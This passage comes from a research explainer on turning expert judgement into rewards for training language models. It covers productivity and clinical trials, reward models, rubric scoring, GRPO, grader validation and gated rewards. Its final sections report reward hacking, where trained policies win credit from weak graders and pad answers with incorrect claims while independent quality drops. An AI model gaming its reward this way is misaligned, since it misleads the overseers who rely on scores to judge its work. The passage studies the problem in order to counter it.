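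The experts who grade AI work also get good feedback on some qualities and poor feedback on others. A lawyer soon hears about a missed deadline, but never learns how the case would have gone if they had sent a gentler letter. A maintainer learns within minutes that a patch breaks the existing tests, but may wait years to find out whether a clumsy design causes trouble, and by then many other changes will have obscured the cause. By this standard, METR's maintainers deserve more trust when they say a patch behaves incorrectly than when they predict that it will be hard to maintain.

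The two conditions are hard to apply because Kahneman and Klein give no measure of how regular an environment must be or how fast feedback must come. They also acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually rely on peers to identify experts. If members of a profession share a mistaken belief, they could therefore pick the people who hold it most firmly as their best judges.

### Research ideas before and after the work

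Months can pass between judging a research idea and seeing its results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well expert opinions of an idea predict its results. In an earlier study, researchers in natural language processing had rated ideas from human experts and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which, and had given the AI ideas higher scores.

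Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within topics they had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

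| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall and the human ideas lost 0.6, which took the AI ideas from clearly ahead to slightly behind. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall for AI ideas is much less likely to be.

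Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few reviewers of the ideas had mentioned. In six AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, which made the work less impressive. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

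A developer who used the original ratings as a reward would have trained a model to produce ideas that sound promising. The ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would score better after the work. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, and the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers would also have pushed both figures toward zero.

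The study's final scores also came from expert reviewers, so it does not compare expert opinion with an outcome independent of opinion. It shows that experts judged differently once they had evidence, which is a reason to collect their judgements later in the process. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and the AI system that generated some of them is now old.

### How developers misjudged their own speed

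In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether programmers know if a tool saves them time. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

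| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed about 80 minutes with it, when they had actually needed about 119. The margin of error is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% increase contradicts the developers' belief that AI saved them time. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that the developers were wrong because they did each task only once, so they could not compare its times with and without AI.

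The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR now thinks AI probably saves developers more time than in early 2025, but cannot say how much.

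TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. The developers may have had some idea of which tasks AI helps with while misjudging how much it helps.

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

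### Better ratings without a clear gain for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that compared expert ratings with what happened to patients. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. About half, chosen at random, used AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes and advises on diagnosis and treatment.

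Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and clearly preferred the work done with AI. The odds that they would consider a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group.

Better ratings therefore did not come with a clear benefit to patients, but the trial does not show that the experts were wrong. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The failure rate was about 20 per 1,000, so preventing 5 would be a substantial gain, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out. They estimate that detecting modest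 differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Good advice also cannot help if clinicians do not follow it. In a sample of 1,000 serious warnings, experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The ratings may have been too favourable, because the experts judged written records and the tool led to fuller notes, which can make the same care look better.

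Two weeks is too short to show some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find a baby's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Finding such a defect could matter greatly over a lifetime without changing the number of treatment failures within 14 days. But one success does not show how often the tool helps, and the clinician can't be certain she would have missed the defect without it.

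### The limits of outcomes

The Kenyan trial shows why developers can't simply replace expert opinion with results. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula needs the right factors, many similar cases, stable conditions and a reliably measurable outcome. Much professional work lacks at least one of these.

Results are often noisy, so a developer needs many of them. Suppose clients win 60% of dismissal cases with one model's letters and 50% with another's. By the usual statistical standards, the developer would need nearly 400 cases per model to compare the two reliably, and each case could last months. A lawyer can compare two letters in an hour. Even if the lawyer's opinion is biased, it may be more useful for training than a result that arrives after the model is obsolete.

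Outcomes also depend on things other than the work. An excellent letter can fail because the client has a weak case. Large collections of records don't remove this problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, compared AI recommendations with doctors' decisions and survival in 13,614 patients with liver cancer. Doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill a patient is, so patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendation may live longer or die sooner for reasons unrelated to the advice. Random assignment, as in Kenya, avoids this but is slow and expensive.

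A poorly chosen outcome can also be as misleading as a poor expert. Becker and colleagues avoided counting lines of code or completed tasks, because AI can make code longer or lead developers to split one task into several without getting more done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

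Some of the outcomes used to test expert judgement are themselves expert judgements. In one of the studies in Dawes's table, judges and formulas had to predict later ratings by faculty. The treatment failures in Kenya also depended partly on judgement, since experts decided which events counted. Such outcomes still have value, because people who know how a case developed have better evidence than people who must predict it.

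Dawes also describes a dispute where the main difficulty was choosing goals. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more effectively, and opponents said the proposed one caused worse injuries. Both sides called on ballistics experts. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named stopping power, little risk of serious injury and little risk to bystanders, and the ballistics experts only rated each bullet on these qualities. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. They found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it. Knowing what each bullet would do did not entitle the ballistics experts to decide how much an injury mattered.

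### Work without a separate outcome

Some qualities have no later result that could confirm an expert's opinion, such as whether a court's ruling is clear and well reasoned. A researcher could test whether readers can restate the ruling or check whether a higher court overturns it, but a badly reasoned ruling can be easy to restate, and the higher court's decision is another legal opinion. Whether a library extension suits the old building beside it is also a matter of judgement. Later generations may dislike the extension, but that would be a new judgement, not a measurement that proves the first one wrong.

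For qualities such as creativity, the considered view of competent people is the only standard available, so it makes little sense to ask whether expert approval predicts results. Amabile defined creativity in much this way. Even here, parts of the work have consequences that someone can check. If visitors keep walking past a library's entrance, it is hard to find, even if architects approve of the design.

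## Turning expert judgement into a training signal

An expert can grade a few hundred answers, but a training run produces hundreds of thousands. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, built a medical training set of about 20,000 prompts and had the model being trained write 16 answers to each, or about 320,000 answers in one pass through the set. A physician who spent a minute on each answer would need more than 5,000 hours to grade them. Developers therefore replace the expert during training with either a reward model trained on experts' comparisons or a model grader that applies a written rubric.

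### Learning a reward from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and change its last layer so that it reads a request x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y). They then train it on pairs of answers in which an expert has picked a winner. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into a probability that the winner wins, and training reduces

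loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

Suppose a lawyer prefers letter A to letter B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. These scores give A a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would raise A's score and lower B's. Because the reward model computes scores from the text, it can also score letters that no lawyer has compared.

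The next step is to train the policy to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The average is over the requests in the training set and the policy's answers to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing the answer to the starting model's probability. It is 0 if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy more often writes answers that the starting model rarely wrote. β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving further away.

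Suppose the starting model writes a clear letter 20% of the time and a muddled one the other 80%. A clear letter earns a reward of 1, a muddled one earns 0, and β is 0.5.

| Share of clear letters | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (starting model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The best policy here writes clear letters about 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would do so over 99.9% of the time. A high β gives up some reward if the reward model is right, but it limits the damage if the reward model is wrong. The reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers because it was trained mostly on answers like the starting model's. Some developers still leave the penalty out. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model without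 it to answer questions about images.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

With a rubric, a model grader reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics, use the standard formula:

score = points earned / maximum positive points

Suppose a rubric for a letter contesting a dismissal gives 5 points for the correct deadline, 3 for naming the right tribunal and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for promising the client a win. The score is the total divided by the maximum of 10. A letter with the right deadline and tribunal but too much jargon scores 0.8. A letter that meets all three positive criteria but also promises a win scores (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. *RAR^2* (2026) states that negative weights count in the numerator but not in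 the denominator. A letter that meets none of the positive criteria and promises a win scores −0.4, which some developers raise to 0.

The score then has to change the policy. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four letters score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are about 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −1.6. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It works the same way with scores from a reward model.

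Gunjal and colleagues write penalties as things to avoid, so a letter earns 4 points for *not* promising a win, and they divide the points earned by the sum of all the weights. The two letters then score 12/14 and 10/14, or 0.86 and 0.71. These scores differ from 0.8 and 0.6, but the advantages stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the spread. The formula does affect average scores reported on a benchmark.

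A rubric score shows a developer which criterion an answer failed, whereas a reward model gives only a number. But a reward model can sometimes learn preferences that experts never managed to write down.

### Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with one training set for medicine and another of similar size for science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, which had 7.5 criteria on average, after reading a reference answer to each question. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, graded the policy's answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared three ways of using criteria:

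- *Explicit aggregation*: the grader checks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted score. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.
- *Implicit aggregation*: the grader sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10.
- *Predefined rubric*: the grader applies the same general criteria, such as being concise, to every answer.

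They also trained policies without rubrics. In one version the grader scored each answer from 1 to 10, and in another it compared the answer with the reference before scoring it.

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat plain marking by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. It also beat marking with a reference answer, by a small but consistent margin. The predefined rubric did poorly because its general criteria did not cover what each question required.

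GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of that gain may come from learning what this grader scores highly. The smaller gain of 7% on the multiple-choice questions is more convincing because those questions have known answers, which largely avoids this problem.

Rubrics also made the choice of grader less important. Across graders of different sizes, policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% when trained with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% with plain marking. The smallest grader benefited most, probably because checking whether an answer mentions a dose is easier than judging the whole answer.

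The weights mattered little. In a separate test on HealthBench, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Dawes also found that equal weights did well when he compared formulas with judges.

### Stretching a hundred expert grades

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted to use very little expert time to train a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. A search system then uses each query to look for passages that contain the answer. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. Bansal and colleagues turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping key names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well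 formed (0.15). Before training, they checked a model grader's scores against expert grades they had set aside.

A simple yes-or-no reward often teaches GRPO nothing. If the policy succeeds with probability p and writes G answers to a prompt, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a 10% success rate and eight answers, this is 43%. Every answer in such a group earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Bansal and colleagues call a reward *dense* if it also distinguishes between degrees of success. They blended the rubric score with a retrieval score that gives more credit when useful passages appear higher in the results:

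reward = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

They tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a. The table shows the best result for the blend, with a at 0.85.

| Reward | Answer found in the top three passages | Prompts that gave GRPO a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (the user's own question) | 71.9% | – |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval score alone | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Retrieval score and expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

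Training with the yes-or-no reward produced worse queries than the original question. The blend beat that reward by 6 percentage points, but about 4 of those came from the finer retrieval score and only 2 from the rubric. The other two values of a gave almost the same result, so the gain doesn't depend on careful tuning. Two model graders not used in training also preferred the final answers based on the blend's queries.

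Bansal and colleagues work at the investment company Vanguard and had financial services in mind, but they ran the test on Natural Questions, a public collection of general questions. They also did not try a rubric written by a model or a layperson, so the 2 points measure the value of adding this rubric, and the experts' input may account for only part of that.

### How much expert authorship adds

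Gunjal and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using different rewards to train policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They then tested the policies on 1,000 other conversations with the physicians' rubrics.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
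| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer. The model's rubrics still drew on some expertise through the reference answers, and without those answers the score fell by 3.9 points. Having GPT-4o, a more capable model, write the rubrics without reference answers recovered part of that loss. The policy then scored 34.2%, close to the result for the physicians' rubrics.

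*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) removed human references. The policy writes eight answers to a health question, and a frozen copy of the starting model combines them into one. The same copy then lists at least five yes-or-no criteria that the combined answer meets, and GPT-4o checks the policy's answers against them. Each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. On two of the three small models trained, these rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

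Direct comparisons of rubrics are less favourable to models. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro picked the same answer as people 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it had written and 82.5% with one written by people. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

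In one pair, a user asks how much 120,000 will produce in savings over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to include a request for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it favours an answer with an invented rate of 3% over a request for the rate. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

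In specialised work, model-written rubrics tend to miss details that experts include, as *RubricRAG* (2026) found when it compared model-written health rubrics with physicians' rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a system that generates finance rubrics with expert guidance, reproduced between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria together with their expected values, depending on the benchmark. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for software agents only slightly less complete than expert ones (4.1 against 4.5 out of 5). The generated rubrics sometimes left out unusual cases, such as what an agent should do when a website limits how often it can send requests.

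Two rubrics can have different criteria and still rank answers alike, so Tkachenko and colleagues compared rankings. They had eight models answer each task and scored the answers with both generated and expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even so, training a small model on the generated rubrics raised its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5% over its starting score. They did not train a model on the physicians' own rubrics for comparison. They still recommend that experts review generated rubrics.

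*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) comes closer to what happens in training. Its researchers edited answers to pass every criterion in a generated rubric, then scored them with the expert rubric. The expert score rose reliably only with rubrics written by Anthropic's Opus 5, and by just 11%. When the researchers instead edited answers to fail the expert rubric, the answers also failed 40% to 65% of the generated criteria they had previously passed. The generated rubrics were therefore much more useful for detecting damaged answers than for improving answers.

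This may explain why model-written rubrics do so well in training experiments. The policies in those experiments were small by current standards, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and probably missed many obvious points that any competent rubric would reward. Once a policy makes all the obvious points, the expert's less obvious criteria should matter more. To test this, someone would have to train a much stronger policy on both kinds of rubric.

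Expert rubrics have faults too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) examined 48 of them and found that 10 gave more weight to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. Tkachenko and colleagues also noticed that the expert-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on its own rubrics, apparently because the physicians who wrote the criteria asked for more than the experts put in their answers. This may be why imitating expert answers did so badly in the table.

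Experts can also contribute without writing criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics that separate published expert writing, such as sections of academic papers, from the policy's drafts. The policy trains on these rubrics, and the process repeats until the rubrics can no longer separate the two. This method uses existing texts, but the rubrics may capture any difference between this particular policy's writing and the experts', including differences that don't affect quality.

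### Checking the model grader

A good rubric is of little use if the model grader misapplies it, so developers compare the grader's decisions with those of experts. Raw agreement can flatter a grader just as it can flatter experts, since one that approved everything would agree with HealthBench's physicians 77% of the time. Developers therefore often use *macro F1*. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", they calculate

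F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

and then average the two results. A grader that approves everything gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", or 0.44 overall.

Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this score almost exactly on a sample of 3,000 judgements before using the grader to study Google's AI summaries of health information. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on the full set. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, checked graders on 52 of the original English conversations.

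| Check | Grader against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English conversations | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

In the two larger checks, the grader agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with each other. It agrees less in the smallest check, but that check covers only 52 conversations, which is too few to be conclusive. Physicians' agreement also varies between HealthBench's themes, from 0.57 to 0.73, so an overall average can hide themes where their judgements offer little guidance.

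These checks cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, and the grader could be better or worse at applying the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. For the Japanese benchmark, two physicians judged answers against the criteria for each case, and reviewers resolved their disagreements. One grader, Qwen3.8-27B, had an agreement score of 0.825 with the resulting verdicts, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians. The grader's score is probably higher partly because the reviewers' corrections made the verdicts less noisy than one physician's opinion.

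Developers also have to decide how much agreement is enough. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with the majority verdict of three senior physicians on 159 answers. The grader passes if it scores at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its margin of error includes their average. Under the second condition, a smaller sample makes the grader more likely to pass because it widens the margin of error.

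Two acceptable graders can produce different scores. *MeditronFO* found that the difference between its grader's scores and those of OpenAI's grader varied with the type of criterion, so adding a constant could not correct for it. The paper compares models only under the same grader. A grader may also favour models from its own developer, so for those models *JHealthBench-L* reports the ranking under a second grader as well.

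Older results were less encouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers about diet and mental health. GPT-4 agreed with dietitians 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%, and telling it to act as an expert raised each figure by 4 points. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could follow.

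The newer graders' results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because those graders checked written criteria, while GPT-4 had to choose the better answer overall. A rubric removes much of the difficulty, but even with human rubrics, the best graders tested by Zhang and colleagues reached about 85%. In one case, a user needed complete replacement code. The grader correctly marked answer B as not providing it, but still chose B for its better explanation.

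### Gates and weighted sums

That grader let a good explanation make up for failing an essential requirement, and a weighted sum can do the same. Suppose a program checks whether a letter states the correct deadline, and an expert rubric scores everything else from 0 to 1. A developer could add the two scores, with 30% of the weight on the deadline and 70% on the rubric. The developer could instead use a *gate*, which gives a letter with the wrong deadline 0 and every other letter its rubric score.

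| Letter | Deadline | Rubric score | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | Right | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| C | Right | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| D | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

Under the sum, the polished letter with the wrong deadline scores higher than the plain letter with the right one. If these four letters form a GRPO group, the average reward is 0.56, so A has an advantage of about 0.4 and training makes letters like it more common. Under the gate, the average is 0.30, and A's advantage is about −0.9.

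Giving the deadline more than half the weight would guarantee that a letter with the right deadline beats one with the wrong deadline. But in a rubric with many criteria, a single requirement rarely has that much weight. In the earlier rubric, the deadline is worth 5 of 10 points, so a letter that gets only the deadline right ties with one that gets everything except the deadline right.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested medical rubrics as a reward before any training took place. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the usual weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model trained on this reward can therefore gain more by mentioning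 extra items than it loses by leaving out the main advice.

Their remedy, ProRubric, is a partial gate. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the deadline and the tribunal form one group worth 8 points, and plain language forms another worth 2. Leaving the penalty aside, a letter with the wrong deadline but the right tribunal and plain language scores 0.5 under the sum and 0.2 with the groups. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. On physicians' criteria that were not used in training, a small model scored 54.1 before training, 36.8 after training with ProRubric, and 26.0 after training with the weighted sum.

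Other designs apply the gate to the whole reward. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gives zero if an agent fails any mandatory requirement and otherwise uses the weighted rubric score. Yu and colleagues give zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. For questions about images, *V-Rubrics* (2026) takes a weighted sum of the final answer's correctness and the rubric score, but a serious error cancels the credit for both.

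Yu and colleagues' method outperformed training with rewards based only on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, because they also changed what the reward measures and how the grader works. For criteria with a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program checks it. The method uses the language model's judgement only for criteria that need it.

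A gate depends heavily on the accuracy of the test or grader that controls it. OpenAI's audits found many coding tests that reject good solutions, and a gate would give those solutions no reward even if an expert rated them highly. Errors also accumulate when a gate has several criteria. If a model grader judges each of five essential criteria correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all five will pass only 59% of the time.

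Gates also bring back the problem with yes-or-no rewards. If the policy gets the deadline right only 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight letters will contain no correct deadline. Every letter in them will earn zero, so those groups give no signal. A weighted sum still gives them one, but it teaches the policy to write letters that look better and still have the wrong deadline.

Bansal and colleagues use a softer gate, multiplying the retrieval score by a number between 0.4 and 1 for how well the query keeps the user's words and by another between 0.5 and 1 for how cleanly it is written. A query that gets the minimum on both keeps a fifth of its retrieval score, so GRPO can still distinguish it from a query that finds nothing.

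## What happens when a model is optimised against expert criteria

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, lawyers who name the right tribunal in a letter probably know the rest of the relevant law too, so naming it is a fair sign of a good letter. If a model earns points for naming the tribunal, it will learn to do so in every letter, and naming it will no longer distinguish good letters from bad ones.

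Reward hacking is the same effect in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps they tested the model on hard HealthBench conversations, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. Both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's reached 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o mini's score had risen to 72% and Claude's had fallen to about 28%. Claude being a stricter grader would not explain why its scores fell while GPT-4o mini's rose. Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality with learned reward models in 2023.

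### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

Suppose a criterion for a letter to a client about a dismissal is that it "states the deadline and explains what happens if the client misses it". If the grader overlooks the second half, a letter that only states the deadline earns the points. A more careful grader would fix this. But if no criterion covers padding or false statements, the model can fill the letter with doubtful points of law that satisfy other criteria, and even a grader that applies every criterion correctly will give it full marks.

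Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers, but its judgements did not affect the reward.

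To measure grader error, they looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They then calculated

share of false credit = points that all three judges reject / all newly credited points

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 100 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 40, the share is 40%.

| | GPT-4o mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
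|---|---|---|
| False credit, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| False credit, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Part of the rise in false credit may come from how the share is calculated. A noisy grader can credit an unmet criterion, reject it at the next check and then credit it again, and each repeat counts as new credit. These errors make up more of the total once the policy has few real improvements left to make. The HealthBench scores don't have this problem, and with the weaker grader they also fell, by about a fifth of the earlier gain.

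The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

### Winning with the rubric and losing without it

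To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical policy trained with the stronger grader and from the starting model. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

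| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims.

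The instructions to the judges probably made the reversal larger. Judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A judge who valued thoroughness more might have reached a different overall verdict, though the fall in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench's conversations, where the answers grew only to about 3,400 characters. There the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the questions that had a clear winner under both methods.

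### Why the harm depends on the domain

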